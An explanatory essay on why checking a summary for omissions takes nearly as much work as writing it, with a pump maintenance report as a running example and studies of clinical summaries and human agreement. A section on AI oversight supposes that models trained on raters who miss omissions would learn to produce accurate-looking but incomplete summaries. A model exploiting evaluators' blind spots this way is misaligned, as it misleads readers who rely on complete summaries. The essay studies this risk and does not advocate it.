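# Why checking a summary for missing content is nearly as hard as writing it

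## What is an omission, and how does checking for one differ from checking a fact?

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer one, called the *source*, which may be a document, a record or a conversation. Anyone who reads the summary instead of the source relies on it to be true to the source and to include everything they need. Language models now write many summaries, including clinical notes drawn from a doctor's conversation with a patient and accounts of a whole hospital stay.

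People who check summaries look for two kinds of fault, additions and omissions. An *addition* is content in the summary that the source does not support, whether the writer invented it or altered something real. Many papers call this a hallucination, and some medical papers call it a commission. An *omission* is important source content that the summary does not express. In medicine, where researchers have done much of the counting, omissions are often more common than additions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians read 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries that found omissions in 47% of them and hallucinations in 42%. Omission rates vary considerably with the setting, and *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports published rates from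 3–4% up to that same 47%.

### A maintenance report in twelve facts

Suppose a technician inspects a cooling pump at a factory and files this report:

1. A technician inspected pump 7 on 3 March.
2. It was the regular six-month inspection.
3. The pump had run for 4,100 hours since the previous one.
4. The technician replaced the shaft seal.
5. The old seal showed ordinary wear.
6. The technician changed the oil.
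7. Vibration at the rear bearing was above the permitted limit.
8. The factory had no spare bearing in stock.
9. A new bearing is due on 17 March.
10. Until someone fits the new bearing, the pump must not run above half speed.
11. The technician repainted the safety guard.
12. The work took three hours.

The operators on the next shift need a summary with room for four facts. They receive this one:

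> The technician replaced the shaft seal and tightened the coupling bolts. Vibration at the rear bearing was above the permitted limit. A new bearing is due on 17 March.

The coupling bolts are an addition, since the report contains nothing about them. The omission is the speed limit in fact 10, and an operator who does not know about the limit may run the pump at full speed on a failing bearing.

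Each numbered fact is a *content unit*, a small statement, at most a clause long, used to count what a summary contains. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) uses units of this size. One of its example sentences, about an executive who left General Motors for Volkswagen in March 1993, contains two units, the change of employer and its date. How finely to divide the content is partly a matter of choice. Fact 9 could just as well count as two units, one for the new bearing and one for the date.

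*Salience* is how strongly a piece of source content deserves a place in the summary, given the summary's purpose and length. Suppose the shift supervisor, thinking of what the operators must know, would have picked the new seal, the vibration, the delivery date and the speed limit (facts 4, 7, 9 and 10). A selection like this, made before writing any sentences, is a *content plan*. *Coverage* is how much of the salient content the summary expresses, which here is three of the four facts.

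The summary leaves out nine of the twelve facts, and eight of those absences are harmless. Any four-fact summary of this report has to leave out eight facts, and the operators don't need to know that the guard was repainted. A missing fact is an omission only if it should have been one of the four included. Papers define omissions differently, which affects how to read their counts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, count as an omission any information that a medical consultation established and the note fails to record, and they grade its severity separately. They acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave facts out. By their definition, the pump summary would have nine omissions before any grading.

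### Where each check starts

To catch the addition, a checker searches the report for support for the statement about the coupling bolts. The checker knows what to look for, and the search ends after twelve lines. An altered fact is no harder to catch in principle. If the summary had given the delivery date as 10 March, the same kind of search would have led directly to fact 9, which gives a different date.

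The missing speed limit gives the checker no such starting point. A checker could compare every statement in the summary with the report, remove the claim about the coupling bolts, and confirm the rest. The summary would then be accurate but still wouldn't tell the operators about the limit. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify", and Lin and colleagues write that there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". The checker has to start with the facts in the source, which may or may not matter.

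Bedi and colleagues give the contrast a formal shape. For additions, they go through the sentences of the summary and attach one label to each: does the source support it, yes or no? For omissions they go through the sentences of the source and attach two labels to each, one for importance (should a good summary keep this?) and one for coverage (does this summary represent it, allowing for paraphrase?). With *u* for a source sentence, the set of true omissions is

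O = { *u* : important(*u*) = 1 and covered(*u*) = 0 }.

If a checker labels single facts instead of sentences, the four facts in the pump summary need four support labels, and the twelve facts in the report need up to twenty-four labels, because each may need one for importance and one for coverage. The checker can skip the coverage label for any fact that isn't important.

### Two judgements in one verdict

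"The summary leaves out the speed limit, and it should not" therefore contains two separate judgements, one about salience (whether the fact belongs in the summary) and one about coverage (whether the summary expresses it). These judgements require different evidence, and a checker can be good at one and poor at the other.

Once somebody has named a fact, checking whether a summary covers it is close to an ordinary fact check run in the opposite direction. The checker starts with the speed limit and looks for it in the summary. Some cases are still borderline. If the summary had included the advice to run the pump gently until 17 March, some readers would say that it covered fact 10 and others would want the words "half speed". Lin and colleagues allow for this by labelling content as absent from a summary, indirectly reflected in it, or directly stated. Two clinicians independently labelled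 300 sentences from hospital records and chose the same label 81.0% of the time. Of their 57 disagreements, 33 were between absent and indirectly reflected, the distinction that decides whether something is missing.

Karkehabadi and colleagues address only coverage, and they place the choice of which fact to check outside their method's scope. Given a fact, the method changes it in the source, leaves the summary as it was, and measures how much the summary's probability drops under a language model. In the pump report, the method would change the delivery date in fact 9 to 24 March. A summary that gives 17 March should then become noticeably less probable, while a summary without the date should hardly be affected.

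A checker can't judge salience from the summary alone. It depends on the reader, since a stores clerk would care about the missing spare (fact 8) and could ignore the speed limit. It depends on the summary's length, because a shorter summary has room for fewer facts. It also depends on the rest of the source. If a thirteenth entry in the report recorded that someone had fitted the new bearing early, the speed limit would have lapsed and omitting it would do no harm. Lin and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of a sentence's salience, which is the probability that a clinician would include its content given the entire record. A checker who has judged salience for the whole source has done much of the work of writing the summary.

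Most methods take this judgement from an outside source, usually a *reference summary*, which is a summary, typically written by a person, that serves as the standard for others. Nenkova and colleagues described comparison with human-written summaries as the most common way to evaluate the content of automatic ones, and Bedi and colleagues use a human-written reference to anchor their importance labels. If the supervisor had written a summary of the pump report, a checker could compare it with the summary under review and see that only the supervisor's included the speed limit.

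References have problems of their own. Nenkova and colleagues point out that different people choose different content when summarizing the same text, and that even one person may choose differently on another day. They therefore collect several references and give more weight to units that recur among them. References can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most frequent kind in the collection for which they give a breakdown. In everyday use there is often no reference. A hospital asks a model to draft a summary because nobody has written one yet. Lin and colleagues address this by training a small model on summaries that clinicians wrote in past years to predict which sentences of a new record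 a clinician would have kept. This estimates salience without a reference, but it reflects what clinicians habitually include, and they sometimes leave out things that matter.

### Why AI oversight depends on the difference

Much of AI training and monitoring consists of judging what a model produces, which works best when judging an output is easier than producing it. The *generator–verifier gap* is the difference between how well a model or a person produces outputs and how well they judge them. For example, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" The paper distinguishes this factual gap from a computational one (checking a solution against finding it) and an aesthetic one (recognising great prose against writing it). Judging whether a summary omits something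 important doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Whether the summary covers a named fact has a more or less definite answer, but whether a fact is salient enough to include is hard to measure objectively, a difficulty the paper associates with aesthetic cases.

Proposals for supervising AI have for years relied on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to help people find flaws in summaries. They said a key assumption of such schemes is that evaluating the helper's work is simpler than evaluating the original task. Jan Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI, gave "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his five reasons for optimism. His evidence included peer review at a large machine learning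 conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported that an automated code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. They suggest this is because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. The test counted only problems that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure how many the reviewer and the people had both missed.

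Leike conceded exceptions to his claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature, and if a reviewer may not run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Checking for omissions may be another exception. If it is, the problem would also affect training, because a model trained on human ratings learns to produce whatever the raters reward. Raters who notice additions but overlook omissions will reward summaries that are accurate line by line but leave out the speed limit.

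### The measures

Studies of omissions report their results in a handful of statistics, and some of these are easy to misread.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction matters a great deal for salience because everybody would leave out most of the facts in a long source. Suppose two engineers each pick four of the twelve pump facts and have only two in common. They agree on eight facts (the two both chose and the six both rejected), or 67%. Chance would give 56%, so kappa is 0.25. The clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study agreed 81.0% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.647 in a version that gives partial credit for near misses on the three-label scale.

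*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for chance in a similar way and uses the same scale. It also works with more than two raters and when raters have skipped some items.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to a checker that gives scores instead of verdicts. For omissions, it is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method reached 0.764 to 0.825 on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, depending on the model that did the scoring, while the best other method they tried reached 0.640. When they subtracted the effect of harmless rewording in the source from a simpler version of the score, the figure dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624, so a good part of the signal came from wording and not from the fact. The models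 had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones, but it suggests that coverage can be hard to score even when someone else has chosen what to check for.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound summaries that a checker wrongly flags. A checker that flags everything finds every omission, so Fox and colleagues treat a detection rate as meaningless unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it. False alarms also waste the time of the people who must look into them. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to raise a problem only when the expected saving outweighs the effort of checking the finding and the expected harm of being wrong, and they accept that it will miss some bugs as a result.

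*Paired discrimination* is how often a judge scores a flawed text lower than the same text without the flaw. Ties count as half, and random guessing would score 0.5. If a judge scores the flawed version lower in four pairs out of ten, ties in four and scores it higher in two, the result is 0.6. Fox and colleagues treat the measure as an upper limit on how well a judge can do, because a checker in a hospital has only one note and no second version to compare it with.

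## Why does finding an omission take most of the work of writing the summary?

The claim that checking for omissions is nearly as hard as writing the summary rests on a short argument:

1. A checker who certifies that a summary has no omissions makes a claim about every fact in the source: either the summary covers the fact, or the fact doesn't deserve a place.
2. Under a length limit, whether a fact deserves a place depends on which other facts compete for the space.
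3. So a checker who can certify any summary of a source must have settled which facts belong in it, and that is a content plan.
4. Choosing the content plan is most of the work of writing a summary.

The claim about every fact follows from the definition of an omission. The inference from that claim to a content plan needs more care, because a checker usually checks only one summary, not every possible one. The claim that finding an omission takes most of the work of writing also needs care, because some writers find wording a summary harder than others do.

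### How the two checks grow

Judging by the label counts for the pump report, checking for additions takes more work as the summary gets longer, whereas the work of finding omissions depends on the length of the source. If the maintenance report were two hundred lines long, a checker would still need only four support labels for the four-fact summary, although each would require a longer search. To check for omissions, the checker would have to consider all two hundred lines.

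The 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues used contain 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. To find out what share of the important omissions their detector caught, clinicians would have had to read every sentence in each patient's record, which the annotation budget didn't allow. The evaluation therefore measured how many of the detector's flags were correct, but not how many omissions it missed.

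A single unsupported statement or omitted fact proves a summary faulty, but ruling out either fault requires checking a whole list. For unsupported statements, that list is the summary itself, which is deliberately short.

### What a length limit does to salience

When a summary has a length limit, a checker has to compare facts with each other to decide which should be included. Without a limit, the checker could judge each fact on its own and ask for everything useful. Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019) note in *HighRES* that a source can have several equally good summaries, because not all of its salient information fits in a given length.

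One way to make the comparison exact is to treat content selection as a knapsack problem, as *On the Trade-off between Redundancy and Local Coherence in Summarization* (2022) does to hold the length of competing summaries roughly equal. Give each fact *i* a value *v*ᵢ and a length *l*ᵢ, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the summary includes the fact and 0 if not. The task is to choose the facts that

maximise Σ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ subject to Σ *l*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≤ *B*,

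where *B* is the length limit. Suppose the operators' summary may have 24 words and uses the report's own sentences. The vibration warning takes 10 words, which leaves 14. The speed limit takes exactly 14. The new seal and the delivery date take 6 and 8, so together they also fill the space. A checker who complains that the summary leaves out the speed limit is therefore saying that the limit is worth more to the operators than the seal and the delivery date combined.

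The value of a fact also depends on which other facts the summary includes. An operator who reads that a new bearing is due on 17 March can more or less guess that the factory had no spare, so fact 8 adds little once fact 9 is in. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, defines importance as a single quantity that combines redundancy (roughly, how far the summary repeats itself), relevance (how well it reflects the source) and informativeness (how much it tells readers that they did not know). Redundancy is a property of the whole selection, so no checker can assess it one fact at a time.

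Summaries written by language models show the same competition. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize four kinds of text at limits of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked which of a set of typical questions a reader could still answer from each summary. Summaries of medical trial abstracts usually named the condition under treatment even at 10 words, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. Leaving out the significance level may therefore be acceptable in a 10-word summary but a flaw in a 200-word summary of the same text.

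### From a plan to a checker, and back

Checking and planning reduce to each other, which means that a solution to either task can be turned into a solution to the other.

Start with a content plan *P* and a summary that covers the set of facts *C*. The omissions are the facts in the plan that the summary does not cover:

O = *P* \ *C*.

For the pump report, *P* is {4, 7, 9, 10} and *C* is {4, 7, 9}, so *O* is {10}. Anyone who has the plan only needs to check whether the summary covers each planned fact. Lin and colleagues' detector works this way. It ranks every sentence in the record by predicted salience, keeps the top *K* (100 in their experiments), and reports those that the summary does not cover.

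They compared this detector, which uses a large language model only to check coverage, with a version in which a large language model judged the salience of every sentence. The salience judgements alone used 10 to 11 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads) as the whole of the first detector. By this measure, judging salience takes about nine tenths of the reading. This probably overstates how much harder it is to judge salience than to check coverage, because the salience judge they describe receives up to 40,000 characters of background from the record with every batch of at most 20 sentences.

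Conversely, a reliable omission finder can produce the content plan from an empty summary. If the finder lists every omission at once, one call is enough, because an empty summary covers nothing and so O = *P*. If it returns one omission at a time, we add each fact to the summary and call the finder again until it returns nothing. For the pump report, it might return the speed limit, then the vibration, the delivery date and the new seal, which together make up the content plan.

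This works only if the finder accounts for the length limit. If it lists all twelve facts as omissions from an empty page, it has only copied the report. When several plans are equally good, the finder must also stick to the one it has begun. Otherwise, it could list the missing spare as an omission after the delivery date has made that fact redundant. Models seem to fill summaries in roughly this way. In the experiment with five length limits, the longer summaries largely kept the content of the shorter ones and expanded on it.

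A writer can get a plan for the summary even from a checker that answers only yes or no. The writer starts with all twelve facts, removes one at a time, and asks each time whether the list now leaves out anything that belongs in a four-fact summary. The writer puts the fact back only if the answer is yes. After twelve questions, the list contains only facts 4, 7, 9 and 10.

The second recipe's conclusion applies to checkers that judge every possible summary correctly. One correct verdict is much weaker evidence. There are 495 ways to choose four facts from twelve, so singling out one plan takes at least nine yes-or-no answers, and a checker can get a single answer right by luck or by noticing one conspicuous gap. The argument is therefore strongest when a checker certifies that nothing important is missing, and weakest when it makes a single claim that something is.

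The two tasks also differ in practice when one model does both. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had models rate how important each typical question was, then compared the ratings with what the same models had included in their summaries. The correlation averaged 0.33 and reached 0.56 at best. The ratings concerned kinds of question for a whole genre rather than facts in one document, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones did better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes well-chosen summaries will apply the same plan when asked what is missing. The reduction shows that the two tasks need the same information, but it doesn't show that a given model uses that information equally well in both.

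### What the writer still does alone

Researchers have long divided text generation into choosing the content and putting it into words. *Select and Attend* (Shen, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) calls these steps content selection and surface realization, and presents a system that lets a user change the selection directly. Checking a summary for omissions requires the first step but not the second, so it is nearly as hard as writing the summary, but not quite.

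*Controlled Text Reduction* (Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues, 2022) isolates the wording step. The writer receives a document with the chosen passages already highlighted and must produce a coherent text that contains all of the highlighted information and nothing else. The highlights may be fragments from distant parts of the document, so the writer has to work out how they connect and fill in whatever the reader needs to follow them. In the paper's hand-labelled data, more than 40% of summary sentences combined phrases from different sentences of the document.

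The pump plan gives a small example. Facts 4, 7, 9 and 10 might become:

> Run pump 7 at half speed or below until someone fits the new bearing, due on 17 March, because vibration at the rear bearing is above the permitted limit. The technician also replaced the shaft seal.

The writer has put the instruction first, merged three lines of the report into one sentence, and added "because", none of which is part of finding an omission.

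Selection's share of the total effort depends on who is writing. A current language model produces fluent sentences easily, but people find it harder. When Slobodkin and colleagues needed pairs of highlights and summaries, they had annotators mark the source passages behind existing summaries, since this was considerably less work than writing new text from highlights. The marking still took about ten minutes per pair, for documents of roughly 850 tokens and summaries of about 120. A checker has a similar matching task. Like the writer, it must select the facts that belong in the summary, but it must then recognise them in somebody else's words instead of putting them into its own. The claim that selection takes most of the work is strongest when the source is long and the summary is short.

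### A reviewer who can ask only about what it can name

A result about lists and answer keys supports the argument more formally, though it applies only partly to summaries. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write the standards for marking others' work, such as the list of acceptable answers to a quiz question. Suppose the question asks for words that mean "to walk slowly" and the draft key contains "amble", "stroll" and "sprint". A reviewer can reject "sprint" just by reading it, but has to think of "saunter" to notice that it is missing.

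Let *V* be the set of all candidates, *S*\* the set of those that truly belong, and *D* the draft. Chen and colleagues' Observation 2 assumes a reviewer with a perfect membership oracle, meaning that whenever the reviewer names a candidate, it learns for certain whether the candidate belongs to *S*\*. It then adds three conditions:

- The reviewer can ask only about candidates that it names.
- It can ask fewer questions than there are candidates outside the draft, |*V* \ *D*|.
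- It has no certificate of completeness, such as the number of members in *S*\* or a list of categories that *S*\* must cover.

By asking about each entry in the draft, a reviewer can find every wrong one, but this doesn't show that the draft is complete.

Suppose the reviewer has used up its questions, and every candidate it named outside the draft turned out not to belong. This is the best evidence of completeness it could have. Because it had fewer questions than there are candidates outside the draft, it never asked about at least one of them, *x*. If *S*\* has no members outside the draft, the draft is complete. If *S*\* is the same except that *x* also belongs, the draft omits *x*. Every question the reviewer asked has the same answer in both cases, so if it certifies the draft, it may be wrong. To tell the cases apart, it would have to name *x*, which means doing the author's job of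 naming the set's members.

Chen and colleagues qualify this result. It rules out certifying that nothing is missing, but a reviewer may still notice a particular gap, since it can think of candidates that the draft lacks. If the reviewer also has a certificate, such as knowing that the key should have ten members, and sees nine correct ones, it knows that one is missing, although it still has to find out which. A reviewer that volunteers candidates may also add wrong ones to the key.

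### When the whole source is in view

A summary's source is finite, and the checker can read it. The pump report has twelve lines that a summary could omit, and this summary covers three. The reviewer can cover the rest with nine more questions. Observation 2 applies only when the reviewer runs out of questions, so it does not apply here. It is also possible to go through every sentence of a hospital record. The salience model of Lin and colleagues scores all the sentences from a stay in about two seconds.

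But the checker also has no oracle. Chen and colleagues give their reviewer perfect judgement and make the candidates hard to find. With a summary, the candidates are all in the report, and judging them is the hard part. You can decide whether "saunter" means "to walk slowly" without looking at the rest of the key, but whether the delivery date belongs in a four-fact summary depends on the other eleven facts. A checker who asks of each fact "Is this important?" might say yes to seven, and would then have to rank those seven to choose four.

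The length limit sets how many facts the summary should contain, so it helps a checker detect an omission only when the summary has room to spare. If the summary already holds four facts, counting them doesn't show whether they are the right four. The limit is therefore not the certificate that Observation 2 excludes.

Discovery remains a problem in two situations. The first is when the source is so long that the checker reads only part of it. The unread pages are then like the unnamed candidates, and the proof applies again. The second is when no single line states the missing fact. The pump report records that the rear bearing vibrates too much, that there is no spare, and that a new one arrives in two weeks. Together, these mean that a bearing failure before 17 March could leave the factory without the pump for days. This may matter more than any single entry, but a checker going line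 by line won't find it. The checker has to combine lines, and twelve lines already make 66 pairs and 220 triples to consider.

A check can be poor even when the task is visible and mechanical. Chen and colleagues showed a model a complete list of 15 words and a simple rule for choosing among them. After adjusting for false alarms, they found that the model was still better at spotting wrongly included words than at spotting missing ones.

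### Cases where the check is easier

Checking for omissions can still be easy when someone else has already chosen part of what the summary should include, or when the checker needs only a small part of that selection to reach a verdict.

A fixed checklist makes omissions easier to find. Suppose the factory requires every maintenance summary to state any operating restriction and any fault awaiting repair. The checker then looks for those two things and doesn't have to judge which content is important. A reference summary helps in a similar way. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes comparing a summary with a reference as more constrained than judging it directly against its source. The study collected its judgements by comparison and assumed that the reference contained the right content.

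Hardy and colleagues tested how judges rate summaries when they are shown what other people considered important instead of having to work it out alone. Ten people read each of 50 BBC news articles and highlighted up to 30 words they considered salient, a limit chosen to suit reference summaries that averaged 24 words. Other people then saw the article with the highlights shaded according to how many people had chosen them, and rated from 1 to 100 whether a summary contained all the important information. The highlights widened the gap between two summarizing systems' coverage ratings from 1.83 points to 5.54. Judges also disagreed slightly less, with a measure of variation falling from 0.83 to 0.80 for one system and from 0.90 to 0.86 for the other. These changes are small given only three judgements per summary, and a wider gap between systems is not necessarily more accurate. The highlights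 steer judges toward the highlighters' view of what matters, and the highlighters often disagreed with each other.

A plan like this still requires the work, but because the highlights depend only on the article, evaluators can reuse them for any number of summaries, and the work per summary falls as that number grows. This helps a researcher who compares many systems on the same 50 articles much more than it helps a hospital, where each record is new and may need only one summary. A general checklist doesn't have to be remade for each document, but it covers only what its author foresaw. The factory's two rules would catch the missing speed limit, but they wouldn't catch the omission of an oil leak that the technician had already fixed and operators should still watch.

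A checker can see that the speed limit should be in the summary without working out the whole plan, because any sensible plan would include it. The checker doesn't need to rank the other eleven facts either, since replacing any fact in the summary with the speed limit would improve it. A careful reader can therefore find a serious omission in seconds, which is a real exception to the claim. But the exception covers only glaring omissions, since noticing that the speed limit is missing doesn't help the reader judge whether the delivery date matters more than the missing spare.

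Suppose a checker compares two summaries, one containing facts 4, 7, 9 and 10 and the other containing 4, 7, 8 and 9. They share three facts, so the checker only has to decide whether the speed limit matters more to the operators than the lack of a spare, and can ignore the rest of the report. Comparison is also common in practice. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared pairs of summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded how confident they were that one was better. Before comparing, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean without having seen the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Reading a summary without its source helps a checker find unclear wording but offers little help with omissions, because a clear summary can give no hint of what it lacks.

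Comparing two summaries can miss content that both leave out. If neither mentions the speed limit, the judge can rank them correctly without ever thinking of it. A model trained on such preferences would not learn from those pairs that the limit was missing. Hardy and colleagues chose absolute ratings for a related reason. They wanted to interpret a system's score without reference to other systems.

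Saunders and colleagues observe that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one, and their training data include separate tasks for finding and verifying flaws. One task gives a model a question and an answer and asks for a criticism. Another also supplies the criticism and asks whether it is valid and helpful. In one of their examples, a model summarizes the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader given this criticism can confirm it by turning to the end of the story, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

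To confirm a suggested omission, a checker still has to judge whether the summary leaves the fact out and whether the fact is important enough to include. But the checker only has to weigh it against the facts already in the summary, which means at most four comparisons for the pump summary. That is far less work than ranking twelve facts, let alone 580. Whether people find more omissions when they have machine-written criticisms has to be tested, and those criticisms may not include every omission.

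Naming the fact may help a small model too. Two of the methods that Karkehabadi and colleagues compared with their own used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first gave the model only the source and the summary and asked it repeatedly whether the summary omitted something. It reached an AUROC of 0.552, barely above chance. The second asked the model about a named fact and averaged its answer with the score of another model that tests whether one text implies another. It reached 0.622. The second method did better, as expected, but it differed from the first in more than naming the fact.

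### How much a spot check can miss

Checkers who lack the time for a full pass may look at a sample instead. Suppose a summarizer leaves out 1 in 50 of the facts that it should include, and a checker tests ten salient facts at random. Each test has a 98% chance of landing on a fact that the summary covers, so the chance that all ten do is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If 2% of the facts that belong in a set of summaries are missing, a checker who tests ten facts at random finds nothing wrong about 82% of the time. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% would take 149 tests. If a single summary should contain exactly 50 facts and lacks one, a checker who tests ten different facts misses the omission 80% of the time, and needs to test 48 of the 50 for a 95% chance of finding it.

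These figures overstate how well a spot check works, because they assume the checker can sample from the salient facts alone. That requires already knowing which facts are salient, which means having the plan. Without the plan, the checker has to sample from the whole source. If a third of the source's facts are salient, as in the pump report, an omission rate of 1 in 50 salient facts becomes 1 in 150 facts overall, and the checker must judge whether each sampled fact is salient as well as whether the summary covers it.

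| Share of sampled facts that are omissions | Chance of missing them all with 10 checks | With 50 checks | With 150 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 36% | 5% |
| 1 in 150 | 94% | 72% | 37% |

Ten random checks will also usually miss unsupported additions if only 1 in 50 statements in a set of summaries lacks support. But a checker worried about additions can instead check every statement in the summary, which may be a page long. Checking thoroughly for omissions requires going through the source. Spot checks are better for estimating how often a summarizer leaves things out across hundreds of summaries. A few hundred tests give a usable rate, even though most individual omissions go undetected.

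## Do people agree on what a summary must contain?

The shift supervisor chose facts 4, 7, 9 and 10 for the operators' summary, and the missing speed limit counts as an omission because it is on that list. Another supervisor might have included the lack of a spare bearing instead of the new seal. If competent people choose differently, a checker who reports an omission may only be expressing a different preference.

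Agreement figures aren't always comparable, because researchers have asked people to do different things. Some asked people to pick content from a source or rate its importance, which measures agreement on salience. Others asked them to look for given content in a finished summary. This measures agreement on coverage, which is usually much higher.

### Picking sentences

The earliest studies used extracts, summaries made by copying passages from the text. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, compared the sentences people chose with those chosen by programs that looked for frequent words. People's choices varied less than chance would predict but considerably more than the programs' choices. The programs' consistency is weak evidence of their quality, since programs that count words in similar ways tend to pick the same sentences.

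Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found little agreement between the sentences different people chose, or between the sentences the same person chose at different times. He suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences instead of one.

Decades later, in *Automatic Text Summarization by paragraph Extraction*, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley obtained two extracts for each of 50 encyclopedia articles. The people who made the extracts chose the most important fifth of the paragraphs or five paragraphs, whichever was more. Mitra and colleagues call the paired extracts surprisingly dissimilar, as does Salton, whose extraction methods they were testing. They had expected some variation, though. They thought some paragraphs clearly belong in an extract, while the importance of many others depends on who is choosing.

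Sanchan, Aker and Bontcheva (2017), in *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization*, measured agreement on 341 forum comments about whether global warming is real. Five annotators per topic each picked 20% of the sentences in every comment. Cohen's kappa was 0.28 and Krippendorff's alpha 0.27. When two people each select a share *p* of the items, kappa translates into the chance that one person's pick is also the other's:

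overlap = *p* + κ(1 − *p*).

For the two engineers who each picked four of the twelve pump facts, with a kappa of 0.25, this gives 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/2, which matches the fact that they shared two of their four picks. For the debate comments, it gives roughly 42%, compared with 20% by chance.

Sanchan and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on repetition. Commenters make the same point in several ways, and an annotator with a quota has to pick one version. When the researchers counted similar sentences as equal, kappa rose to 0.36 according to the paper's text and 0.38 according to its table. But kappa in the table is also 0.38 when only sentences with a perfect similarity score count as equal, so paraphrase can't fully explain the rise.

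### Fifty summaries of one article

Two people who want the same fact in an extract may copy different sentences to get it. To avoid this problem, van Halteren and Teufel, in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, compared the content of summaries that people had written in their own words. They collected 50 summaries of about 100 words each, all of one BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They divided the content into *factoids*, splitting a piece of information only when at least one summary contained part of it without the rest. For example, "the suspect is Dutch" and "the suspect is male" are separate factoids.

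A single summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, and the whole collection contained 256. Only three appeared in every summary, and together they state that Fortuyn was murdered. Lowering the bar for consensus adds content gradually:

| Share of summaries that include each factoid | Number of factoids | Length of a summary built from them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 words |
| At least 90% | 5 | 6 words |
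| At least 75% | 11 | 20 words |
| At least 50% | 19 | 47 words |
| At least 30% | 45 | 104 words |

A 100-word consensus summary therefore has to include some facts that most of the writers left out. Van Halteren and Teufel looked for groups of writers who shared a point of view and found no clear ones. They did find a clear scale of importance, with nearly all writers agreeing on a small core of facts and steadily fewer agreeing on the rest.

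The number of factoids kept growing as Teufel and van Halteren added summaries. In *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, they report a follow-up with 20 summaries of a second article, where the growth again showed no sign of levelling off. They attribute the growth about equally to new content and to their way of counting, which splits an old factoid when a new summary contains only part of it. The total of 256 also includes 87 factoids that are not in the BBC report, because writers added what they knew or misread the text. Most of the writers were Dutch students working in a second language. The total therefore overstates how many facts in the source people consider worth including, but these problems don't explain why so few facts were common to nearly all the summaries.

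### Agreeing on what a summary contains

Given a list of factoids, the same two researchers agreed closely on which ones each summary contained. They marked the summaries separately and reached a kappa of 0.86 for the Fortuyn article and 0.87 for the other article, about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. They agreed less when each drew up a list of factoids for the Kuwait article, with a kappa of 0.70.

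In a recent pilot study, *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) report a strict kappa of about 0.65 for annotating salient propositions, which are mostly single clauses. This kappa measures agreement on which propositions a summary covers, so it isn't evidence that people agree on which ones matter. Each of the 32 documents already had five summaries, and the annotators marked which of the document's propositions each summary mentioned or drew on. A proposition's salience is the number of summaries that use it, from 0 to 5.

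Many of the disagreements were about statements that combine several parts of the source. For example, one summary said that some people were disappointed by the sites chosen to display NASA's shuttles, but the article contained only individual complaints. Kappa rose to about 0.84 when Zeldes and colleagues excluded such loose matches and treated propositions with the same information as interchangeable.

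The study's evidence about salience comes from the people who wrote the summaries. Among the propositions that appeared in any summary, the largest group appeared in only one of the five. For people, places and things, the largest group appeared in no summary, but the next largest appeared in all five. Writers seem to agree more on who and what a text is about than on which statements to repeat. That agreement is of limited help in catching omissions, since the operators' summary mentions the right bearing but leaves out the speed limit.

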